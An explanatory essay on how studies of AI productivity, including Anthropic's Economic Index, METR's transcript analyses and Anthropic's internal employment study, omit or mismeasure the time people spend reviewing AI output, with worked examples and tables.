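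Only review added because of the AI should reduce the estimated time saved. People also reread their own work, and the 84 minutes presumably include that. If the colleague in the legal department would spend ten minutes on the summary no matter who had written it, those minutes should count toward both the time with AI and the time without it. The saving is then 1 − 52/94, or 45%.

To correct the average for all users, a researcher would need to know how many of them review the output. With identical transcripts, the average saving could be 50% if everyone with such a task spent 25 minutes on review, 62% if 60% of them did, and 80% if nobody did.

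A manager who sends the summary unread does finish in 17 minutes, but errors may take time to fix later. If one unread summary in ten contains an error that takes four hours to fix, that adds an average of 24 minutes per summary, almost as long as the review would have taken. The estimates also leave out this time.

The effect of leaving out review time also depends on how long the task is estimated to take without AI. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) asked Claude slightly modified versions of the same questions about a million conversations from November 2025. Claude's estimates averaged 3.1 hours without AI and 15.4 minutes with it. With these estimates, adding 25 minutes of review would reduce the time saved only from 92% to 78%. The earlier study used the median estimate for each type of task, which may partly explain why its figure was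 1.4 hours rather than 3.1.

When review time is missing, comparisons between tasks can be less reliable than the averages. Appel and colleagues found that AI sped up tasks by a factor of 12 when the prompts required a college education to understand, and by a factor of 9 when they required a high school education. If both kinds of task take two hours without AI, the first takes 10 minutes with it and the second about 13. Four extra minutes of review on the college-level task would be enough to reverse the order, and complex work probably takes longer to check.

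### Why an error found later still counts as a success

Appel and colleagues also had Claude judge whether it had completed each task successfully. It rated 67% of chat conversations and 49% of API records as successful. Each API record contained only one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so Claude often could not see whether the user objected afterwards.

The team tested the chat labels by comparing them with a researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations whose users had sent feedback. The researcher also read transcripts, so the comparison could not reveal errors that surfaced only after a conversation ended.

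Suppose the purchasing manager sends the summary with the wrong notice period. The contract is in the transcript, so Claude could notice the mistake when it judges the conversation, but it may misread the clause again and label the task a success. If the finance director finds the error a week later, the label stays the same, because the transcript Claude judged ended with the summary. If the manager then opens a new chat to have the summary corrected, that conversation may count as a second success, and no failure would be recorded.

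The label can also be too pessimistic. Claude may judge a draft to be a failure even though the manager then fixes it by hand in five minutes. The share of tasks that turned out well could therefore be higher or lower than 67%.

The stricter "verified success" measure that Anthropic used for Claude Code should exclude some cases where the model overestimated success. But the label doesn't change if a bug appears a week after the session.

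Errors that nobody mentions before the conversation ends may matter most for long tasks. In the API data, Claude's success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In chat it fell more slowly, and the trend line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. On METR's benchmark, which gives models a fixed set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 50% at two hours. Anthropic suggests that the gap exists because chat users break work into steps and correct Claude along the way, and because they bring tasks they expect to work. Both explanations are plausible, but longer tasks also give more chances for such unmentioned errors.

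### How success rates lower the productivity forecast

Anthropic's 2025 study used the time savings to forecast that current models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, assuming the whole economy adopted them within ten years. Appel and colleagues acknowledged the criticism that the benefits will be smaller if workers must validate the output. To allow for this, they multiplied each task's gain by its success rate, which lowered the forecast to 1.2 points based on chat and 1.0 based on the API.

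In these forecasts, the gain is the natural logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it. For the 84-minute task, the gain is ln(84/17), or about 1.60. Multiplying by a success rate of 0.67 lowers it to 1.07, the same as if 12 minutes of review had raised the time with AI from 17 minutes to 29.

| What the calculation includes | Minutes with AI | Time saved | Gain (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
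| Time in the chat | 17 | 80% | 1.60 |
| Time in the chat, with the gain multiplied by 0.67 | 29 (equivalent) | 66% | 1.07 |
| Time in the chat and 25 minutes of review | 42 | 50% | 0.69 |
| The same, with a third of tasks redone by hand | 70 | 17% | 0.18 |

A success rate is a poor substitute for review time because people have to check all the output to tell good from bad. The adjustment also counts a failed task as saving no time, when it may actually add time. A manager who discards a bad summary and starts again spends time on the chat and the review, then the full 84 minutes. The last row of the table shows the average if this happens in a third of cases. That assumption is pessimistic because people can often repair a draft instead of discarding it.

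Appel and colleagues defend their adjustment with a more favourable case, in which a task has several parts and workers use AI only for the parts it does well. Multiplying the gain by the success rate is then reasonable. But workers must know beforehand which parts those are, and the manager didn't know that Claude would get the notice period wrong.

The report also models bottlenecks, which are tasks that AI barely speeds up and that hold back the rest of a job. If workers cannot easily substitute one task for another, the forecast falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, before any allowance for failures. Review could become a bottleneck, because a person who receives drafts five times as fast still reads at the same speed. But the model uses a standard list of the tasks in each occupation, which may not include checking AI output.

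### METR's analysis of its own staff

In February 2026, METR published a similar analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which seven of its technical staff had produced in January. METR wanted a cheaper alternative to experiments, which have become harder to run because more developers now refuse to take part if they have to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

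GPT-4o shortened the transcripts but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. To measure the time spent with AI, METR counted every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window only once even if the person was using several agents.

The windows are more reliable than Claude's guess because they use recorded times, but they can still miss review. In the reminder example, the developer typed messages at 10:00 and 10:19. If the windows start on the hour, METR's method counts 20 minutes, whether the developer spent the time testing the program or getting coffee. If the developer had instead read the code for another half hour and written "commit it" at 10:49, the method would still have counted 20 minutes.

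The rules for judging success also make people who don't check look more productive. GPT-5 is instructed to count a request as successful if the user moves to a new topic without complaint, while rejected work is credited with no minutes. Suppose the agent's first fix is faulty, and an engineer would need an hour to write a good one. A developer who moves on after 10 minutes appears to work six times as fast as without AI. One who finds the fault, sends the code back and has a working version after 30 minutes appears to work only twice as fast.

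METR's estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. It calls them a "soft upper bound" on the true gain and gives several reasons:

- People use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. For one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated hours in a sample of eight pull requests.
- Staff specialise, so they would have done their own tasks faster than a typical experienced engineer.
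- GPT-5 judged each transcript separately, so it missed work that a later session undid.
- In most of the 34 cases that METR checked, GPT-5 estimated a longer time than the staff did. It was usually within a factor of two or three.

Several staff members also estimated their own speed-up at the end of the day, and every answer was lower than the method's central estimate.

Uncounted review time is another reason to expect a smaller gain. Suppose the person with the largest speed-up sends messages over two hours and produces work that would otherwise take 26 hours. If they spend another two hours reading and testing it, in time windows with no messages, the speed-up falls from 13 times to 6.5 times. At the bottom of the range, two counted hours produce work that would otherwise take three, so one more hour of review removes the saving.

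The person with the highest estimate of time saved ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR says it is unclear whether working in parallel is a real improvement, because the extra tasks may be less valuable. People can't read the output of two agents at the same time, so part of the gain may come from giving each task less attention.

### When a trend is still informative

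Anthropic considers its time estimates useful for comparing tasks and tracking changes, even though the absolute values are uncertain. This is a reasonable defence, because a constant error cancels out when researchers subtract one estimate from another. The argument matters for METR's study in the 2026 pilot, which compared Claude's estimates of unaided time with the time people took using different Claude models. According to Anthropic, early results indicate that people work significantly faster with newer models than with older ones. Anthropic gives no figure for the speed-up and describes METR's write-up as unfinished.

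For the error to cancel out, review time per task must not change with the model. Suppose people need 30 minutes in the chat with an old model and 17 with a new one, for a task that takes 84 minutes unaided. Transcripts show the saving rising from 64% to 80%. The real change depends on review:

| | Minutes in the chat | Minutes of review | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 25 | 55 | 35% |
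| New model, same review | 17 | 25 | 42 | 50% |
| New model, more review | 17 | 38 | 55 | 35% |
| New model, less review | 17 | 5 | 22 | 74% |

If review time stays the same, the improvement is the 13 minutes shown in the transcripts. If review takes 13 minutes longer, there is no improvement. If review takes less time, more time is saved than the transcripts show, but part of that saving may come from letting more errors through.

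Leaving out review time distorts the ratio between two models' speeds even when review takes equally long for both. By chat time alone, the new model is 1.8 times as fast as the old one (30/17). With 25 minutes of review added to each, it is 1.3 times as fast (55/42). Without review data, a claim that one model saves more minutes than another can therefore be more reliable than a claim about how many times faster it is.

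Review time probably changes from one model to the next. A better model gives people less to correct, and they may come to trust it more, which would shorten review. It may also write longer documents or change more files, which would lengthen review. Users may also bring harder tasks to a new model, a problem Appel and colleagues raise about their own success rates. Transcripts can show some changes in the mix of tasks, but not how long people spend reading.

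Estimating effort from finished code avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had three models estimate the human hours behind each of about 7,500 pull requests, based on the description, the commit messages and a sample of the changed code. Abandoned chats don't inflate such an estimate. But it measures how much work the code represents, not how long people spent reviewing it.

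An experiment can compare models without relying on a model's time estimates. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Any checking they did during those hours presumably counted towards the total. But they could check a faster script by running and timing it, whereas the purchasing manager has to read the contract.

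## Joining usage records to finished work inside an organisation

An employer can often find out what happened to AI-assisted work by joining exported AI sessions to its own code, contracts and emails. It can learn whether code from a session was kept, or whether a contract summary later caused a dispute. These outcomes are evidence of what got past whatever checking took place.

### How to match a session to its product

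A join needs a key, which is an identifier that appears in both sets of records. Code is the easiest case, because a coding agent's log can contain the identifier of each commit the agent makes, which also appears in the project's history. The number of a support ticket or sale works as a key if it also appears in the session. For the contract summary, the firm could use the contract's reference number if it appears in the text the manager pasted. Otherwise the firm has to match by person and time, which quickly becomes unreliable. If the manager has Claude summarise three contracts one afternoon and emails three summaries that evening, only three of the nine possible pairs are correct.

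Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing totals instead of single tasks. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, joined telemetry on two coding agents at Microsoft to personnel records and pull requests. For part of the study, they matched the records by engineer and week. This method can show that engineers merge more pull requests in weeks when they use an agent, but not which pull requests the agent worked on.

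The firm also has to choose a time window. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted a pull request only if engineers merged it within 28 days of creating it, which makes early and late months comparable. Catching faults usually takes a longer window. If the manager's summary gives the wrong notice period, nobody may notice until the firm tries to leave the contract two years later, so with a 90-day window the firm would record the summary as sound.

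When a page mixes AI and human writing, the firm needs a rule for deciding who wrote what. Suppose the summary contains twelve statements, of which the manager corrected one and rewrote two. Labelling the whole page as AI-written would credit Claude with the manager's corrections, while labelling it as the manager's because a person edited it last would blame the manager for any errors in the other nine statements. The firm can avoid both mistakes by comparing the original response with the sent page, statement by statement. The three edits this reveals are evidence of checking, but they don't show whether the manager checked the other nine statements.

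Some researchers identify AI-written code by the co-author line that Claude Code adds to commits by default. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that relying on such signals misses people who use AI without leaving any. An employer with its own telemetry has better data to start from, because it knows who had access to the tool and who used it.

The last step is to track what happens to the finished work. For code, the firm can look for reverts, which undo an earlier commit, and for bug fixes that replace some of the original lines. For a contract summary, it can look for a corrected version or a dispute over the terms. Rework, meaning later changes to finished work, is a weaker sign of a fault than a revert, because people also change sound work when their needs change. All of these signs depend on somebody using the work, so a faulty summary that nobody opens again will show none of them.

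### An early case from customer service

Usage records are easy to join to finished work in customer service, because the chat with the customer contains the AI's suggestion and often the result as well. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used this link to study a rollout that began in 2020. The software suggested replies to support staff, who could edit or ignore them, and the company's records showed how many problems each person resolved. Among 5,172 workers, access to the software raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average.

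The most experienced workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. A log of suggestions and clicks would not have shown the fall in quality. These workers may have accepted suggestions that were worse than what they would have written themselves, but the results don't show how carefully anybody read a suggestion before sending it.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

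Anthropic is both a provider and an employer, so it holds the session logs and the finished work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines AI usage records with employment records, output measures for several jobs, staff surveys, calendars, Slack communication patterns and interviewers' scorecards. It also draws on interviews with 17 employees. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the study, explains how the study defined each measure.

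| Finding | How the study measured it |
|---|---|
| In August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked | Running time of sessions that employees started, including subagents (helpers that an agent starts itself) but not waits of over 30 minutes, divided by headcount times 40 hours a week |
| Interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person | Share of the elapsed time in sessions |
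| Reading all their agents' output would take non-technical staff half their week | Output tokens (the units in which a model writes), at 0.75 words each and 250 words a minute |
| "Meta-work", such as managing agents, rose from 10% to 22% | A classifier's labels for a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries |
| Engineers produced more code after adopting agents | 192 engineers who adopted agents, compared with 74 who had not |
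| Agents' code and handwritten code had similar deletion and revert rates | Code by the same person, in the same month and the same directory |

Some accounts of the study change the meaning of these figures. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* article, reports that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, but the 22% is a share of chats. Accounts also disagree on when agents' hours overtook employees'. Bot Mutiny gives May 2026, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gives March. The two accounts may count different agents. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, also gives March, but for a total that includes agents running without an employee's direction.

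The six-to-one ratio is a poor measure of how much work people would have to check. If an engineer's agent runs five subagents for an hour, each subagent's hour counts, even if the result is a single page. The ratio also depends on assuming a 40-hour week. If employees worked 60 hours, it would be four to one.

The 80% figure includes time when a session waits because its user is in a meeting or busy with another agent, so it does not show how long people spend examining what agents produce. Suppose an employee has five sessions open for an hour, and each waits for 48 minutes. That adds up to 240 minutes of waiting, but the employee has only 60 minutes, so reading can account for at most a quarter of the waiting and possibly none of it. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.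 An idle agent may not be a problem, and the person who makes it wait may be doing something more useful.

For the comparison of engineers, Wilmers and colleagues dated adoption from the first month in which somebody used an agent at least five times. Their method, called two-way fixed effects, treats each engineer's monthly output as a sum:

output = engineer's usual level + general level that month + effect of adoption

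If adopters went from 20 commits a month to 50 while the others went from 20 to 25, the estimated effect would be 25 commits, because the method subtracts the others' increase of 5 from the adopters' increase of 30. This removes lasting differences between engineers and changes that affect everyone, such as the company's growth.

The comparison doesn't remove differences in timing. An engineer may start using agents when they join a project that needs a lot of new code, in which case their output would have risen anyway. *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes the study's acknowledgement that "tool adoption is not random". The comparison is decent evidence that agents helped engineers write more code, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed that code.

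The study has less evidence on quality outside engineering. It tracks contracts for the legal team, deals for sales staff and invoices for the staff who pay them. Anthropic reports that it is processing more contracts, but the count would rise just as much if every contract contained a wrong notice period. The study can use reverts and deletions to look for such errors in code. The equivalent for contracts would be a record of later amendments, disputes and missed deadlines, each linked by a key to the original session.

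### How much anyone can have read

Reading speed, which can rule out a full reading of a single turn, also limits how much of a week's output a person can have read in full:

share read in full ≤ hours spent reading / hours needed to read everything

Hochstein reports the hours needed in four parts of the company, taken from a chart in the study. The table below shows the resulting limits for someone who spends the whole working week reading and for someone who spends ten hours reading.

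| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Limit with 40 hours of reading | Limit with 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 100% | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 100% | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% | 2% |

The claim that reading would take non-technical staff half their week therefore omits a wide range, from 30% of a 40-hour week in marketing to more than the whole week in finance.

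Engineers could not have read everything their agents wrote in a week. At the assumed reading speed, it would have taken them 420 hours, and a week has only 168. Even at ten times that speed, they would have needed 42 hours. The calculation does not show whether marketing staff read all of their AI output.

But people don't have to read all of an agent's output to check its work. An agent that changes 14 lines of the contract reminder program may also write thousands of words of commands, explanations and abandoned attempts. A developer who reads only those 14 lines has still read all of the finished work. The limit should therefore be calculated from the number of words in finished work, which could be far smaller than the number in the full output. Careful checking is also slower than reading. The purchasing manager needed 20 minutes to compare a one-page summary with the contract, though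 reading the page would take about two.

People can also check a sample. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and a manager reads 60 of the 1,000 at random. The manager has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but on average the sample would contain only three of the 50 faulty summaries. Sampling can be a good way to supervise a process even when nearly all of its output goes out unread, as long as people act on the errors they find.

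Tests and other models can do some of the checking too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code reviews its code now that Claude writes roughly 90% of it. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which suggests people did little of the reviewing. A study that counted review rounds would rate this code among the most thoroughly reviewed in the company. That rating might be accurate, but it would be wrong to count those rounds as human checking. A model that reviews another model's work may also repeat its mistakes, for example by misreading a clause in the same way.

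Some checking has therefore probably moved from reading output to setting up systems that check it. The rise in meta-work from 10% to 22% of chats fits this, since meta-work includes arranging for one agent to review another. But it also includes writing instructions and building dashboards, so the rise alone doesn't show that checking increased.

### What similar revert rates mean

Wilmers and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the shares of agent-written and handwritten code that engineers deleted or reverted. They compared code from the same person, month and directory, so they did not mistake differences between careful and careless engineers, or between stable and fast-changing parts of the project, for an effect of the agent.

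A similar revert rate can come about in several ways. Ignoring reverts for reasons other than faults, the rate depends on how much code is faulty, how many of the faults reviewers catch before the code goes in, and how many of the rest come to light within the study's 90 days:

revert rate = share faulty × (1 − share caught in review) × share of the rest found in time

With invented numbers, three very different situations produce the same rate as handwritten code:

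| | Faulty before review | Caught in review | Rest found within 90 days | Reverted | Still faulty after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten code | 10% | 60% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Agent writes better code, people review less | 5% | 20% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Agent writes worse code, people review more | 20% | 80% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Equally good code, less review, faults surface late | 10% | 20% | 25% | 2% | 6% |

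In the last row, the revert rate is the same as for handwritten code, but three times as much faulty code remains in use. This could happen if engineers write so much code that they rarely return to any of it.

Faults might also stay hidden in code that few people use. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR suggests that some of this may be barely useful code that people would never have bothered to write by hand. Some of the increase may also be wordier code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Dividing by that figure would reduce the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's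 researchers, but some colleagues at METR disagree.

The 90-day window also leaves out the most recent code. Wilmers and colleagues published on 16 October 2026, so nothing committed after 18 July had been in place for 90 days. The revert finding therefore can't fully cover code from August, when agents' hours reached six times employees' hours. If review became less thorough as agents did more, the effects might not have appeared yet.

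Engineers also choose which jobs to give to an agent, even within one directory. If they hand over the easy ones, agents' code should be reverted less often than handwritten code, so equal rates would be a bad sign. The opposite is true if they hand over the tedious, error-prone ones.

The lack of a significant difference also doesn't mean that the rates are equal. Suppose a study compares 2,000 handwritten commits with 2,000 agent commits, and engineers revert 2% of the handwritten ones. The margin of error on the difference would be nearly 0.9 percentage points, so the study would probably find no significant difference even if the true rate for agents were 2.5%, a quarter higher. Reporting a confidence interval for the difference would be more informative than saying only that it was not significant.

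Even a precise result would not show whether people check less than before, because both kinds of code may go through the same review. If engineers became less careful with everything, both revert rates could change together and the gap between them could stay at zero. Anthropic could study changes in checking with the records it already has, but it would need to compare code from different periods and track each period's code for the same length of time.

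According to Park, the study also looked at signs of quality that don't depend on someone finding a fault later. These include comments that switch off automatic warnings, notes marking unfinished work, and tests labelled unreliable because they pass on some runs and fail on others. They are available as soon as an engineer commits the code, but they can't reveal a wrong notice period in an otherwise tidy-looking program.

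### Motives and generality

The study drew criticism partly because of its timing. The *Guardian* reported that Anthropic could list on the stock market as early as November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the newspaper that the study reads like the work of a company that wants people to invest in it, and that no outside auditors had assessed it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute found it strange to describe human attention as a "bottleneck".

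Posada's objection is strongest for the results that favour the product, such as the higher output and the similar revert rates. Anthropic published totals and charts without the underlying data, so outsiders can't test a longer window or a different definition of agent-written code. The reading figures are less obviously good publicity, since they imply that engineers can't read most of what their agents write, but they also promote the product by showing how much the agents produce. As Baker's complaint suggests, the company could instead conclude from the same figures that it produces too much for people to keep up with.

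Anthropic is an unusual company to generalise from, although Wilmers and colleagues suggest that it could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. Its employees use a tool the company makes, it tripled in size in a year, and one employee described "eternal pressure" to work fast and to use Claude for everything. Staff who build a model may know its weaknesses better than a purchasing manager does, but may also trust it more.

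Even this company has no record of some checking. The study calls private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages "invisible, confusing, and discouraged", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. If colleagues check an agent's work together in those meetings, the calendar records only that they met.

### Records from other firms

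Microsoft's rollout gives some support to the finding on output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without the agents, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. They built the comparison from engineers who had never used either tool. Repeating the analysis with a made-up start date in October 2025 showed no effect, which makes it less likely that adopters' output was already growing faster before they began using the agents.

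Like the study at Anthropic, this one comes from a company that sells such tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also warn that counting merged pull requests favours small, frequent changes and that their data may miss drawbacks such as more complicated code. Their 28-day window ends when somebody merges the code, so a fault that appears later would not change the result.

The clearest evidence about review comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, and link the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code to code changes, project tickets, calendars and personnel records. They compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all.

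After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 23% and lines of code by 30%. The number of completed tickets, which teams close once the work is in use, did not increase significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Tickets didn't appear to become larger either. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

Longer reviews alone would be weak evidence of more checking, because a pull request may spend the extra time in a queue, and automated reviewers can write comments. The rise in revisions is stronger evidence, because it suggests that reviewers found something to change. This is consistent with agents writing worse code and people reviewing it more, although reviewers could also have become stricter. A firm that tracked only reverts would miss these corrections, because developers made them before merging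 the code.

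## Linking usage to surveys, recordings and official records

Chen and Stratton could follow work at 718 firms because they all used the same software to track their engineering teams. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the contract summaries, lesson plans and tax questions that people bring to a chatbot, often through a personal account. To find out what happened to that work, researchers have to ask people about it, watch them do it, or match their usage to someone else's records.

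| Method | Who joins the records | What people agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Survey tied to usage | The provider | Answering questions, which the provider links to their sessions |
| Company interviews | Nobody; the evidence is what people say | An anonymous conversation |
| Donated logs | Outside researchers | Handing over their chat history and filling in a questionnaire |
| Screen recordings | The researchers who run the trial | Working on camera, usually for pay |
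| Matching in a protected environment | The provider, with a supplier of other data | No separate sign-up |
| Official statistics | A national statistics office | Answering a survey, which the office links to its registers |

### Surveys tied to usage

Anthropic acknowledges that its tool for analysing usage showed only what happened within conversations, and that learning how people use the outputs requires asking them. In April 2026 it launched the Economic Index Survey of a random sample of Claude users. It matched their answers to sessions from mid-May to early June.

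None of the published results covers whether people check AI output. Anthropic reports how much of their job people think AI can do, what they think about their pay and job security, and what they hope for in the next decade. The closest result is that 69% said AI had improved the quality of their work. They must have looked at the work to form that view, but they may only have glanced at it.

Linking survey answers to usage showed that people who delegate more of their sessions were about as likely as others to say that they learn more with AI, and more likely to say that AI makes their skills more valuable. Transcripts alone could not have shown either. If the survey also asked people how often they check AI output, Anthropic could compare their answers with how often their sessions contain no sign of checking.

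Linking a survey to usage logs matches a person's answers to a sample of their sessions, but it doesn't show which sessions an answer describes. If a purchasing manager says "I usually compare summaries with the source" and the sample contains 15 sessions with no record of checking, nobody can tell which of the 15 involved a comparison.

The respondents also differ from US workers as a whole. About 30% work in computer and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment, and only 12% are women. If people in computer jobs checked the output in 80% of their sessions and everyone else did so in 50%, the overall rate would be 59% in the survey but 51% in a sample that matched US employment. Researchers can correct for occupation by giving some answers more weight, but they can't correct in the same way for the absence of people who ignore surveys, who may also be more likely to ignore errors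 in AI output.

Anthropic's second route is Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude interviews people. Anthropic says that, for sessions since 23 March 2026, it may combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude usage and compare their answers across several studies. This would let Anthropic follow changes in people's habits over time. The tool is available only on the Free, Pro and Max plans, so it leaves out company accounts.

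The Interviewer's data policy contains nothing about checking AI output and sets no fixed list of questions. Anthropic asked about checking in the 129 interviews it published in September 2026 but did not link the answers to usage.

People may also not be fully frank with the provider. Anthropic's staff can read Interviewer answers if they need to, and the company may share them with outside researchers or journalists, subject to the participant's choices. Someone who sent a client a report without reading it may prefer not to mention it.

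A single provider's survey would still capture only part of some checks. The Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026) reports that 60% of US workers rerun the same prompt through several tools because the first output wasn't good enough. Each provider then records what looks like an ordinary session, and only the user has seen all the answers. The Index is published on the website of Glean, which sells AI software to employers and so has a commercial interest in how people see the problem.

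### What 58 companies said about review

Interviews can cover the company accounts that most studies of transcripts leave out. For *Working with AI* (2026), three Anthropic economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 US firms that use Claude. The interviews included nearly 300 uses of AI, according to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech account of the study.

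Interviewees mentioned review more often than any other difficulty. They mentioned having too much AI output to review 49 times, resistance from employees 43 times, the need for expert review and testing 42 times, and regulation four times, according to a count that the news site The Decoder made from one of the study's charts and AI Founders relayed. About 19% of the uses had not yet produced any business value, and in roughly a quarter of those, the time spent on review had cancelled the time saved.

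These counts are good evidence that review takes up a lot of time in some firms. They are weaker evidence of how common review is, because a firm where nobody reads the output has no review backlog to complain about. One person may also have raised the same difficulty several times.

虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account, describes a firm that introduced an AI tool for approving documents and hoped to double its reviewers' output. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, while others still need more than ten. In six hours, the first group could approve 180 documents and the second at most 36. Managers have considered offering gift cards to speed up the slower reviewers. The faster reviewers may be experts who know where to look, or they may be approving documents without checking them. Before rewarding either group, the firm would need to know how many errors each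 one misses.

At one firm, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. At a law firm, junior and senior lawyers now review AI drafts together so that the juniors learn to judge documents they no longer write. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some companies have moved staff to tasks that models can't do, including code review. In each case, the provider's log would contain the draft but probably nothing about who examined it.

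The person who checks AI output is sometimes not the person who prompted it. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", long AI-written messages that heavy users send to colleagues. One employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. The sender's session ends when Claude finishes writing, and any checking is left to the recipients, who never opened a session. Usage logs therefore miss this checking, as would a survey that asks users whether they check their own output.

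Faisal notes that the interviews were anonymous, which should encourage candour, and that the researchers chose a varied set of firms rather than a representative one. All 58 are customers of the company that asked the questions. University researchers have less at stake in the answers. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) studied more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing for a working group at MIT, though its main question was how generative AI could lead to better jobs.

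### Donated chat histories

People can often download their own chat history and share it with researchers, who then don't need the provider's cooperation. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories this way from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, explained the research to them, and paid them more than the local minimum hourly wage. Their main analysis covers 1,057 people.

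The questionnaire asked about age, gender and country, but not about checking. The method would still suit a study of checking well, because a researcher who holds the chats can ask about particular ones. For example, the researcher could show the purchasing manager the May conversation about the supplier's contract and ask what happened to the summary. A provider can't do this with a survey that links answers to aggregated usage.

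In another part of the study, 212 participants in India also donated their Google searches and their YouTube searches and viewing history. These records come even closer to the missing evidence because they can contain signs of checking that the chat log lacks, such as a search for a medicine two minutes after the person asked ChatGPT for its dose. Zaman and Garimella used the records for a different purpose, to compare what each type of record reveals about a person. They also discarded ChatGPT's responses, which a study of checking would have to keep.

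Privacy risks keep researchers from simply publishing such a collection. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. They removed the messages in which people described themselves, then had an openly available model guess the writers' country, gender and age group from the rest. On the F1 scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a user's history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

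Guessing that a writer is a woman in Nigeria narrows the search for anyone who also knows her trade or employer, though it doesn't identify her on its own. Such guesses are also unreliable for comparing how carefully men and women check AI output, because the model took half of the women for men. It placed no user aged 45 or over in the right age group.

Donors differ from other users in ways that probably affect checking. They do paid tasks online and are willing to hand over months of private chats. They can also delete embarrassing chats first, and the study dropped the least active tenth of users. The purchasing manager may have no right to donate a conversation that contains the firm's contract, so the highest-stakes work is the most likely to be missing.

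### Screen recordings and the trouble with METR's follow-up

Screen recordings can show how long people spend checking AI output, which providers' logs do not record and people may misremember. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity. When developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 43 minutes of an eight-hour day.

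The trial also shows how recordings and questionnaires can support each other. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of code the AI wrote, and the recordings make it plausible that they spent real time doing so. Recording this work exposed little because open-source code is public, but a law firm would find it hard to let researchers record work on its clients' contracts.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that by then many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged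 some people from taking part.

In the first trial, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the second, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, but both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the second trial.

The damage would be smaller in one respect for a study of checking. Researchers can measure how long people review AI output without a comparison to work done by hand, so nobody has to give up AI. They need that comparison only to find out how much review AI has added.

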